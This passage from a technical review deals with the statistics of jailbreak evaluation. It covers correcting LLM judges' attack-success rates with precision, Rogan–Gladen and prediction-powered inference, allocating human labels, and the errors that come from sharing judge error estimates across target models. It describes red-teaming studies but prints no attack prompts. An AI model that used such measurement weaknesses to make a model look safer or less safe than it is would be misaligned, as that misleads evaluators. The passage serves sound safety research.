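The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, as Gao recommends. This ignores successes the judge missed, which is reasonable here because its recall is 0.977. They used a separate precision for each prompt source, 0.553 for WildJailbreak and 0.484 for HarmBench's jailbreaks.

They could not do this for individual models. Even in the first audit, a separate precision for each model would have come from only 20 to 24 responses, and some of the intervals reached zero. One for each prompt would have come from at most two labels. The two sources had enough labels for usable estimates, though the intervals are still wide, at 0.428 to 0.675 and 0.363 to 0.601.

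The correction lowered the mean attack success rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%), which means about half of the apparent successes were false alarms.

The average is more trustworthy than the corrected differences between recipes. Multiplying by precision assumes that the precision is the same for every recipe. The Rogan–Gladen formula instead assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same. With the second audit's values of 0.977 and 0.368, the two methods give similar averages but very different results at the extremes:

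| Data recipe | Reported rate | Corrected by precision | Corrected by Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reported rate | 46.4% | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| Highest reported rate | 66.4% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

The reported gap is 20 points. Multiplying by precision shrinks it to 10 points, while the Rogan–Gladen formula widens it to 33. The published interval for the recipe with the highest rate runs from 28.9% to 40.4%, which excludes the Rogan–Gladen estimate for that recipe. The interval accounts for the chance selection of labelled responses but not for the choice between the two corrections' assumptions, and the audit has too few labels per recipe to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

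### Correlations between models

The correction barely changed the study's main result. Multiplying all of a model's success rates by the same number doesn't change its correlation with other models, but the correction used two slightly different numbers, one for each source, which changes it a little. The gap between models from the same pretraining run and models with different pretraining seeds went from 0.173 to 0.168. Chang and colleagues therefore kept the uncorrected correlations as their main figures.

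However, this kind of correction can't remove errors that vary from prompt to prompt. Two models from the same pretraining run write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make the models look more alike than they are. The audits could not detect this because they rarely included two responses to the same prompt.

The researchers therefore labelled another 1,200 responses, three from each of four models on 100 prompts. Without a correction for the small number of responses per prompt, the human labels gave average correlations of 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models with different pretraining seeds. The difference is 0.156, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's verdicts on the same responses gave a difference of 0.203.

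So the pattern does not depend entirely on the judge, at least for these four models. The judge may still exaggerate it. The interval for the judge's difference minus the human-label difference runs from −0.060 to 0.157, and its upper end is as large as the human-label difference itself.

### Signs that the errors do differ

These extra labels also allow a closer look at individual models, since each of the four has nearly 290 coherent responses. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and success rates.

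| Pretraining run, post-training seed | Judge's success rate | Human success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 49.3% | 26.7% | 32% |
| 1, 2 | 45.3% | 28.6% | 25% |
| 2, 1 | 49.3% | 33.9% | 25% |
| 2, 2 | 47.0% | 31.4% | 24% |

The judge reported the same success rate for the first and third models, but people found a difference of seven points. If the responses were independent, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least seven points about 6% of the time by chance. The gap is also the largest among six possible pairs, so it is only weak evidence that the judge treats the two models differently.

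A change in safety training had a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues retrained models from the same data recipe with different safety data and labelled 200 of the models' responses. The judge's precision was 0.759 and its recall was 0.888. False positives made up 5.4% of all responses, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%, compared with 26% across the four models in the table.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since the interval for the 5.4% is only 3.0% to 8.5%. Perhaps the new safety data trained the models to refuse in plainer language that WildGuard recognises more easily. The judge reported an average success rate of about 25% for the retrained models, which would have been impossible if its false-positive rate had still been 26% or 37%.

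The researchers compared only precision and concluded that they could not distinguish 0.759 from the 0.748 that the second audit had found for the same recipe. The 0.748 figure came from ten flagged responses. The false-positive rates are better evidence, and they suggest that one error estimate should not cover models with different safety training.

### Two annotators who disagreed in one direction

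The human labels also have a weakness. Two of the researchers independently labelled every response in both audits as a refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent, without seeing the judge's verdict or the target model's name. Their kappa on whether a response was a refusal was 0.766 in the first audit and 0.768 in the second. They settled all their disagreements, 227 in the first audit and 73 in the second, through discussion before comparing any labels with the judge's verdicts.

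Two people labelled every response. When they disagreed over whether a response was a refusal or non-harmful compliance, the same person nearly always chose refusal. This happened in 27 of 28 such disagreements in the second audit and in 145 of 152 in the extra set of 1,200 responses. The person who chose refusal in these cases had also registered the study's predictions.

Their discussions may not have removed the difference. They still didn't know the judge's verdict or the model, but they could see who had given which label. In the extra set, the final label matched the label from the person who had registered the predictions in 214 of 332 disagreements, and the other person's label in 102. The researchers didn't record this split for the second audit.

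Labelling more responses as refusals lowers the human success rate and the judge's measured precision. In the most extreme case, all 28 disputed responses in the second audit would have been wrongly labelled as refusals, and the judge would have flagged them all as successes. Correcting those labels would raise the human success rate from about 30% to 37% and the judge's precision from 0.53 to about 0.66, ignoring the design weights. About a third of the judge's reported successes would still be false. The correlation result also held with either person's labels alone, with differences of 0.144 and 0.124.

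After the first audit, the researchers also added a rule to the labelling instructions that a response is a refusal if it keeps the framing of the request but leaves out the content. Such responses are probably common with role-play templates. The new rule may therefore explain part of the drop in precision on HarmBench's jailbreaks, from 0.602 in the first audit to 0.484 in the second.

### A 152-item sample without weights

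Most studies check their judge with far fewer labels. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether philosophical arguments can make a model abandon a position, for example by denying that it has a lasting self that could hold one. Their judge, GPT-4o, scored each response 0 if the model held its position, 1 if it partly gave way and 2 if it gave way completely. They compared its scores with human labels on 152 items, stratified by model and outcome so that both kinds of outcome were well represented.

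When a score of 1 or 2 counts as a success, the judge agreed with the main annotator on 77.6% of the items. A second person labelled only 30 of them, and the two people agreed on 21 (a kappa of 0.395). Au and Noronha conclude that unclear cases near the boundary, rather than a systematic failure of the judge, cause most of the errors. That is plausible, but with 30 items the confidence interval for human agreement runs from 52% to 83%. An overlap this small could also easily miss a one-sided difference like the one Chang and colleagues found.

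The published counts are unweighted. The judge flagged 103 of the 152 items, and people confirmed 81 of those. People also found 12 successes among the 49 items it did not flag. The raw recall is therefore 81/93 = 0.87, and the raw false-positive rate is 22/59 = 0.37.

But the judge flagged 68% of the sample and only about 51% of the 720 responses in the main test. If the sample came from those 720 responses, each flagged item represents about 3.6 responses and each unflagged item about 7.2. With these weights, recall falls to 0.77 and the false-positive rate to 0.23. The adjustment uses the same weights for every model because the sample has only 19 items for each of the eight model configurations, even though their attack success rates, based on the judge's labels, range from 23.3% to 86.7%.

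## Where to spend 200 human labels: stratified prediction-powered inference

Researchers can use human labels to test a judge, and can also combine them with the judge's verdicts on thousands of other responses to estimate the true success rate and a margin of error. The size of that margin depends partly on the formula and partly on which responses people label.

Take the judge from the first invented study, with R at 0.90 and F at 0.15, which reports 30% when the true success rate is 20%. It now labels 5,000 responses. People label another 200 chosen at random from the same population, and the judge labels those too. Without the judge, the 200 human labels would estimate the rate with a variance (the square of the standard error) of

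θ(1 − θ)/m = 0.16/200 = 0.0008

where m is the number of human labels. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.0008, or 5.5 percentage points. Any method that uses the judge has to beat this figure to be worth the trouble.

### Rogan–Gladen with 200 labels

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and supply an interval for it. Three estimates contribute to the uncertainty: the reported rate, from n judged responses; the false-positive rate, from the m₀ true failures that people found; and recall, from the m₁ true successes. The variance is

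[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)²

About 160 of the 200 labelled responses will be failures and 40 will be successes. The three terms in the brackets are then 0.000042, 0.00051 and 0.00009, so uncertainty about F makes up almost 80% of the total. Dividing by 0.75² gives 0.00114 and a margin of 6.6 points. The estimate is less precise with the 5,000 judge verdicts than it would be with the human labels alone.

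The correction uses the 200 labels only to learn R and F. It ignores the share of successes among them, 40 of 200, which is itself a decent estimate of the true rate. Lee and colleagues worked out that for the correction to beat human labels alone, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the true rate is not 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model responses, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

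They also suggest choosing how many successes and failures to label, since the two contribute unequally to the margin. For this judge, their rule gives about 148 failures and 52 successes, with a margin of 6.7 points, compared with 7.8 for an equal split. A random sample happens to do as well as the rule, at 6.6 points, because the rule is an approximation for judges that rarely err. A quota of true successes is also hard to fill, because nobody knows which responses are successes until people have read them.

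### Subtracting the judge's mean error

Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need R or F. It takes the judge's average over the 5,000 responses and subtracts the judge's mean error on the 200 that people labelled:

estimate = judge's rate on the 5,000 − (judge's rate on the 200 − human rate on the 200)

In a typical sample, the judge flags 60 of the 200 and people find 40 successes. The judge's rate in the sample is 10 points too high, so the estimate is 30% − 10% = 20%.

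Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance:

p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)F + θ(1 − R) − (p − θ)²]/m

The bracket is the variance of the judge's error on a single response, where the error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. False alarms are 12% of responses and misses 2%, so the bracket equals 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13. The total is 0.21/5,000 + 0.13/200 = 0.00069, which gives a margin of 5.2 points. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect.

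Still, prediction-powered inference barely improves on the human labels alone, because it corrects too much. Suppose the 200 labelled responses happen to include 66 that the judge flags, instead of the expected 60. Among flagged responses 60% are true successes, compared with 2.9% of unflagged ones, so the six extra flags add about 3.4 successes, and people find about 43 in total. The human labels alone give 21.5%, which is 1.5 points above the true rate of 20%. Prediction-powered inference gives 30% − (33% − 21.5%) = 18.5%, which is 1.5 points below it, because it subtracts all six extra flags as if every one were a success.

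A tuned version, known as PPI++, applies only part of the adjustment:

estimate = human rate on the 200 + λ × (judge's rate on the 5,000 − judge's rate on the 200)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. The variance is

θ(1 − θ)/m + λ²p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λθ(R − p)/m

and the value of λ that minimizes it is

λ = n/(n + m) × (share of successes among flagged − share among unflagged)

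Here the coefficient is 0.96 × (0.60 − 0.029) = 0.55. In the sample with 66 flagged responses, the tuned estimate is 21.5% − 0.55 × 3% = 19.9%, with a variance of 0.00047 and a margin of error of 4.3 points. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels on a large random sample, no standard method does better than the tuned estimate. Fitting θ, R and F together by maximum likelihood does equally well.

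On a target model with a true rate of 5%, the same judge is much less help:

| Method | 95% margin, true rate 20% | 95% margin, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.6 points | 6.7 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 5.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |

At a 5% success rate, the plain method is far worse than ignoring the judge, because the human labels vary little when successes are rare but the judge's errors vary about as much as before.

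### Why an ordinary judge saves so few labels

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the best achievable variance in a form that shows what a judge is worth:

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. It equals J²θ(1 − θ)/[p(1 − p)], where J is Youden's J. If J is 0.75 and the true rate θ is 20%, ρ² is 0.43. The 200 human labels and 5,000 verdicts together are then as informative as 340 human labels. Judging a million more responses would raise that only to 350, because ρ² caps the saving in human labels at 43%.

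For this judge, the cap falls from 56% at a true rate of 50% to 18% at a true rate of 5%, so a judge saves the fewest labels on the best-defended models. Real judges are often worse. WildGuard's results in the second audit by Chang and colleagues imply a ρ² of 0.31.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using two GPT models as judges and treating a random 10% of each dataset, or 40 to 50 votes, as the human labels. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. The plain method's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the tuned method's were 27 to 30. The textbook interval for that many human labels alone is about 25 points wide, so using judges this weak did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

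Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's error rates. If the researchers knew R and F exactly, the variance for the 5,000 verdicts and 200 labels would be

θ(1 − θ)/m ÷ (1 + ρ²n/m)

and the margin would fall from 4.3 points to 1.6. This explains the appeal of borrowing error rates from an earlier study, and how much precision a study can appear to gain by pretending to know them.

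### Neyman allocation

So far people have read a random sample. But the judge's verdicts are available before anyone starts reading, so the researchers can use them to choose the sample. The simplest way is to divide the responses into two strata, flagged and unflagged, and label some of each. If stratum h holds a share W of the responses, people label n_h of them, and the labels in it have a standard deviation (or spread) of S, then the estimate is the sum of each stratum's human success rate times its W. Its variance is the sum over the strata of

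W²S²/n_h

Adding one label to a stratum lowers the variance by about W²S²/n_h², where W is the stratum's size, S is its spread and n_h is its number of labels. If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label from the second to the first makes the estimate more precise. At the best split no such move helps, so WS/n_h is the same in every stratum. Each stratum should therefore get labels in proportion to its size times its spread, a rule called Neyman allocation.

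| Stratum | Share W | True successes | Spread S | W × S | Labels out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 0.30 | 60% | 0.490 | 0.147 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 0.70 | 2.9% | 0.167 | 0.117 | 88 |

The margin falls to 3.7 points, including the small uncertainty about the strata's sizes. Without the judge, a random sample would need about 440 human labels to reach the same margin.

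For strata based on the verdict alone, the ratio of flagged to unflagged labels works out as

√(RF / [(1 − R)(1 − F)])

which is 1.26 here and doesn't depend on the true rate. The same judge calls for 112 and 88 labels on a target model with a true rate of 5%, where the calculated margin is 2.0 points compared with 3.0 for human labels alone. Stratification is therefore most useful where the tuned correction is least useful. A judge with fewer false alarms needs more of the labels on its unflagged responses. With F at 0.05, the split would be 82 and 118.

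The exact split matters less than avoiding an extreme one:

| Flagged / unflagged labels | 95% margin | Misses found, on average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 140 (in proportion to size) | 4.3 points | 4.0 | none |
| 100 / 100 | 3.7 points | 2.9 | none |
| 112 / 88 (Neyman) | 3.7 points | 2.5 | none |
| 180 / 20 | 5.6 points | 0.6 | none |
| 200 / 0 | 2.2 points | 0 | −2.0 points |

An equal split is almost as good as the optimal one and doesn't require knowing R or F. All of these estimates need design weights. Human labelers would find about 70 successes among the 200 responses in the Neyman sample, so a researcher who forgot the weights would report a 35% success rate.

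Labelling only flagged responses gives the smallest margin in the table but biases the estimate downward. If researchers count every unflagged response as a failure, they estimate the rate as 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%, with a 95% interval of about 15.8% to 20.2% in a typical study. Intervals built this way would contain the true 20% only about 56% of the time. The bias equals θ(1 − R), so a judge with a recall of 0.60 would cause an error of 8 points.

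Prediction-powered inference can't correct the estimate with a sample like this. The judge's rate on the labelled responses is 100% and the human rate is 60%, so the method would subtract 40 points from the reported 30% and give −10%.

### Ten strata by judge score

A yes-or-no verdict allows only two strata, but many judges also give a score or a probability. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided responses into ten equal groups by judge score, applied the tuned correction to each group with its own λ, and added up the results weighted by group size. Stratifying improves the sample, and using a separate λ for each group gives the judge more weight where its scores are informative.

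The best allocation follows Neyman's rule, using the spread of the human label minus λ times the judge's score. This spread is unknown before people have labelled anything, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives a response a 90% chance of success, they assume its human label has a 90% chance of being "success", which gives a variance of 0.90 × 0.10. If the judge's confidence is badly wrong, the allocation may be poor, but the estimate of the success rate stays valid in large samples.

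They tested the method on model-written summaries, on answers that must be supported by a cited document, and on photographs of galaxies. Compared with intervals from human labels alone, the unstratified tuned method gave intervals about 10%, 20% and 25% narrower on the three datasets. At best, the stratified version raised these figures to 20%, 30% and 35%. On the summaries, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 without the judge. (An interval 20% narrower would be worth only about 470 ratings, and doubling the value of the ratings takes a reduction of 29%, so the figures probably describe different points on the graph.)

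The gain from stratifying depends on the strata being different. In a simulation with two identical strata, stratifying neither helped nor hurt. None of the datasets contains jailbreaks.

### Gains from sampling and gains from estimation

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested stratification, correction and reallocation separately. A study that combines all three can't show which one produced its gain. The researchers used three datasets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems, all with complete human labels. They hid the labels, revealed about a quarter of them according to each procedure, and compared each estimate with the result from the full set of labels.

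Their reference procedure sorts the responses into ten groups by judge score, labels the same fraction of each, and takes the weighted average of the human labels. It doesn't use the judge's scores in the estimate. Without the score groups, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the right answer) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference datasets and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

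Adding a correction to the reference procedure then lowered the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible coefficients, calculated from all the hidden labels. A regularized correction fitted to the revealed labels changed the error by between −2.5% and +0.5%. On the preference datasets, a similar correction without any score groups lowered the error by 5% to 38%. Stratification and correction used the same information, so whichever was applied first produced most of the gain.

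With the invented judge, labelling 60 flagged and 140 unflagged responses, in proportion to their numbers, gives a margin of 4.3 points. The tuned correction on a random sample gives the same margin, because it corrects for an imbalance between flagged and unflagged responses that the proportional sample doesn't have.

Unequal allocation is a separate source of improvement because it can put more labels where human judgments vary, but it is also the riskiest step. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to allocate labels, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, but the changes ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the best case, the human labels in the five lowest-scoring groups didn't vary, so additional labels there would have been wasted. In the worst case, the rule cut the highest-scoring group from 25 labels to five because the judge was almost certain about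 it, although people accepted only 77% of the answers in that group.

A jailbreak judge could easily cause the same problem. If it confidently flags long, detailed responses that turn out to be useless, an allocation based on its confidence would give those responses almost no human labels. Liu and colleagues found that making the judge's probabilities less extreme before allocating lowered the error in 20 of 27 cases, while making them more extreme raised it in 26. They recommend starting by labeling the same fraction of responses in each of five to ten score groups. That starting point is easier to improve on when responses are split only by verdict, since 100 labels for each verdict is close to optimal for a judge like the one in the example.

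More precise rates for individual systems didn't always produce better rankings. With 250 labels for each of the 19 systems, allocating labels by the judge's confidence identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the reference procedure. With 100 labels each, the figures were 85.8% and 89.9%. When researchers label the same questions for every system, errors that go in the same direction can cancel out in the comparison. Choosing different questions for each system can lose some of that benefit.

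### Bounds on the judge's error rates

Shen and colleagues try to get more out of the labels by ruling out implausible error rates. Their method finds the values of θ, R and F that make all the observed counts most likely, while keeping R and F within limits taken from the human labels. If people find 40 successes and 160 failures, and the judge flagged 36 of the successes and 24 of the failures, the limits are roughly 0.82 to 0.94 for R and 0.12 to 0.19 for F. These are 75% credible intervals, chosen to be narrow enough to affect the estimates.

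The stratified version sorts responses into three equal groups by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, with its own limits. In the main tests, the researchers allocated labels using a rule like Fisch and colleagues'. One test measured how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments. Another, closer to jailbreak research, measured how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe responses in the SafeRLHF dataset, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge.

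Without strata, the limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is equivalent to having 10% more labels. With strata, the reduction reached about 23% on the toxic comments and just over 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. As in the other studies, most of the improvement came with stratification.

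The estimate is biased if the limits exclude the true error rates. Limits based on the study's own labels are wider when there are few labels, which reduces this risk. However, the method then uses the same labels both to set the limits and to fit the model, which Shen and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover.

### Sampling near the judge's threshold

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) used judge scores to choose which responses a person would label in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, a study of jailbreaks that include images. Their judge scored responses from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a success. One person labelled 250 responses, about 60 from each of four experimental conditions. The researchers stratified the responses by score band and oversampled the two bands on either side of 0.5 so that plain refusals wouldn't fill the sample.

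Sampling more heavily near the threshold follows the logic of Neyman allocation, provided that human labels vary most there. It would work badly if the judge were often wrong about responses with very high or very low scores, because those bands would get few labels and each label would carry a large weight.

The researchers say they weighted the strata to estimate how far human labels would move each condition's success rate. But the four published changes match the unweighted differences in the sample. In one condition, for example, the judge counted 36 successes among 69 responses and the human annotator counted 41, a difference of 7.2 points, exactly the published change. The sample deliberately over-represents borderline responses, so the weighted changes should differ from the unweighted ones. The published figures are probably unweighted, since the weights are unlikely to have had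 almost no effect in all four conditions.

### Too few labels in a stratum

Dividing 200 labels among more strata leaves fewer in each. With 100 labels on one of the preference datasets, Liu and colleagues had 40 strata, 30 of which got two labels each. Using five score groups instead of ten reduced the error there. Two labels are enough to calculate a spread, but the result is often zero by chance, which makes the interval too narrow. For one question-answering system with 100 labels, 95% intervals contained the true value only 85.5% of the time.

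Even with only two strata, one can have too few labels when successes are rare. At a true rate of 5%, only 0.6% of the unflagged responses are successes, and a random sample of 88 would contain no successes 58% of the time. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 88 reaches 4.2%, and since this stratum holds 81% of the responses, the true overall rate could be up to 3.4 points higher than the estimate. The calculated margin of 2.0 points is too small for such a sample.

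A small pilot can misjudge the spreads used to allocate the remaining labels. At a true success rate of 20%, a pilot of 40 random labels would include about 28 unflagged responses, with a 44% chance that none of them is a successful jailbreak. In that case, the researchers would conclude that unflagged responses hardly need checking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pilots that used a fifth of the budget led to larger errors than allocation by judge confidence for all 19 question-answering systems, when both procedures pooled the pilot labels with the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

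This happened because the estimated spreads were unstable and because the pilot's results influenced the weight given to its own labels, which biased the estimate. Averaging the pilot's allocation with the one based on judge confidence gave smaller errors than judge confidence alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on the preference datasets. The intervals were still too narrow.

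### Labels from another model

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled responses come from the same population as the judged ones. Suppose people labelled 200 responses from a different target model with a true success rate of 50%, and that the judge's R and F are the same on both models. The judge marks 52.5% of the labelled responses as successful, so its mean error is 2.5 points. For the first model, the plain method gives 30% − 2.5% = 27.5%, although the true rate is 20%. The tuned method does worse, giving about 34%, because it relies more on the human success rate in the labelled sample. Weighting the other model's labels by the first model's strata gives 33%.

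The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 20%. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for using it, despite its wider margin. In simulations with a true rate of 50%, they varied the rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Whenever the two rates differed, the plain method was biased and Rogan–Gladen was not. This advantage depends entirely on R and F being the same for both models.

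## One error estimate for two models: Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

Suppose two target models each have a true attack success rate of 20%. The judge catches 90% of the successful attacks on both, but it wrongly counts 10% of the failed attacks on model A as successes and 20% of those on model B, perhaps because B's refusals include long explanations. The measured success rates are then 26% for A and 34% for B, and the 8-point gap is due entirely to judge error.

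The researchers then label equal numbers of failed attacks from each model and pool them, which gives an F of 0.15. With the pooled value, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives

A: (0.26 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 14.7%

B: (0.34 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 25.3%

The correction widened the false gap to nearly 11 points. With a separate F for each model, it would have given 20% for both.

### Why the mismatch is divided by J

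Let R and F be the judge's true rates on one target model, and R\* and F\* the shared estimates, with J\* = R\* − F\*. Putting the reported rate, θR + (1 − θ)F, into the correction and subtracting θ leaves

error = [θ(R − R\*) + (1 − θ)(F − F\*)]/J\*

For model A this is 0.80 × (−0.05)/0.75, or −5.3 points, and for model B it is +5.3 points. When few attacks succeed, a mismatch in F causes a much larger error than an equal mismatch in R.

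Both models' corrected rates subtract the same F\* and divide by the same J\*, so F\* cancels and the corrected gap between the models is the reported gap divided by J\*. Here the reported gap is 8 points, so the corrected gap is 8/0.75 = 10.7 points. If J\* were 0.30, the corrected gap would be about 27 points.

Fiedler shows that a different estimator can't avoid this. Even when R and F are the same for both models, the reported gap is only J times the true one, so any method that uses another model's labels has to divide by J. Tuned prediction-powered inference normally gives the judge less weight as J falls, but to use another model's labels without bias, it must set its coefficient λ to 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

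A shared correction keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't help decide which is safer. It increases the reported gap and its margin of error by about the same factor, so a gap with the wrong sign looks about as certain as before. The correction can fix only the size of the gap, and only if R and F are the same for both models.

### The case for sharing

Sharing one error estimate between models is safe if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly a success, not on which model wrote it or how it is written. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption on practical grounds. Researchers normally use the same judge and instructions for the labelled and new responses. Human labels are expensive, so a labelled set tends to stay fixed while new responses arrive in batches with different success rates. Lee and colleagues accept that the length or style of a response,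 or the type of prompt, could break the assumption.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that using the same panel of judges for every target model leaves the gaps between models intact, because the panel's biases shift all the rates in one direction. The study counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges from different model families confirm it. Even if the panel's error rates are identical for every model, only F cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's, and the gap still shrinks by a factor of J. The study also checks that the order of the models holds when the number of votes required changes. This is a useful test of the voting rule, but it would miss an error that all five judges make on one model's style of answer.

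Timm and colleagues base a similar claim on their human labels. Their judge missed 21 of 85 true successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and 37 of 161 on Grok 4.3 (23.0%). This is weaker support for sharing one error estimate than it looks, because they balanced this part of the sample between flagged and unflagged responses. Among the unflagged responses, 20% of Gemini's and 36% of Grok's were true successes. If the judge flagged a tenth of each model's responses in the full data, its recall would be about 34% on Gemini and 23% on Grok.

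The leaderboard's largest contrast probably doesn't depend on differences in recall between models. A random search found 63 attacks on Grok 4.5 that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in some domain, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. People had found no true successes in 200 responses from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models. Differences in recall could more easily affect the comparison between Grok's 63 attacks and Gemini's 18.

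### Exam answers in biology

Fiedler tested sharing one error estimate between two models on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Here a "success" is a correct answer, so R is the fraction of correct answers that the judge accepts and F is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts.

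A random third of the questions served as the labelled set and the rest as the test set. For the shared correction, Fiedler applied the error rates measured on Qwen to both models, as a researcher might if only the older model had labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject | True gap | Judge's raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | Separate tuned estimate |
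|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |

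In biology, Gemma 3 was better than Qwen 2.5, but it scored well behind under the judge. After the shared correction, it appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to the same mistake, with a raw gap of −11.5 points and a corrected gap of −21.8.

| Subject | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
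| Mathematics | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.49) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.61) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Engineering | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.44) | 0.45 (0.34 to 0.55) | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) |
| Law | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.27) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |

Mistral Large was hardly better than chance at judging Gemma's biology answers. Most of the difference between the two models came from R, as the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. It accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from each model. The error formula predicts that using Qwen's rates for Gemma would lower Gemma's estimate by about 46 points. The published estimate is 24.4%, while the true accuracy is 76.6%.

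Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The tuned estimate had the right sign, but its interval also excludes the true gap. This last failure seems to come from the labelled questions, which happened to favour Gemma, more than from the judge. The published intervals imply that Gemma answered about 81% of the labelled questions correctly and Qwen about 68%, a gap of 13 points compared with 4.8 on the test questions. The tuned estimate relies mostly on the labelled questions because the judge is so weak.

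The problem is milder in mathematics, where J is moderate for both models and the interval for the difference in J includes zero. Even so, the shared correction showed Gemma behind with high confidence, although the two models are practically tied. In law, the raw gap is almost exactly right, but only because the judge overrated both models by about 39 points and the two errors cancelled.

Fiedler also ran simulations with a true gap of 5 points. When J differed between the models by only 0.05, the shared correction's 95% intervals missed the true gap too often, even for moderately good judges. When J was 0.30 on one model and 0.60 on the other, the shared correction gave a less accurate estimate of the gap than the judge's uncorrected labels. These simulations set recall equal to specificity (one minus F), which is fairly lenient. Higher recall raises the measured rate and higher specificity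 lowers it, so the errors from a difference in both partly cancel, and they cancel completely at a true rate of 50%.

### Human checks on five target models

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,389 jailbreaks that they had built, of two to six messages each, on five models. They had people check a subsample of the verdicts from two judges, Llama Guard and a GPT model with written criteria, and they report the results for individual target models. They don't give the number of labels, but every published rate is consistent with 149 labelled responses per model. The counts below and the values of R are based on that number.

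| Target model | Failed attacks | Flagged by Llama Guard | F, with 95% interval | R, Llama Guard | R, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 | 9 | 60% (36% to 80%) | 81% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 5 | 56% (27% to 81%) | 81% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 | 8 | 18% (9% to 31%) | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11 | 0 | 0% (0% to 26%) | 78% | 92% |
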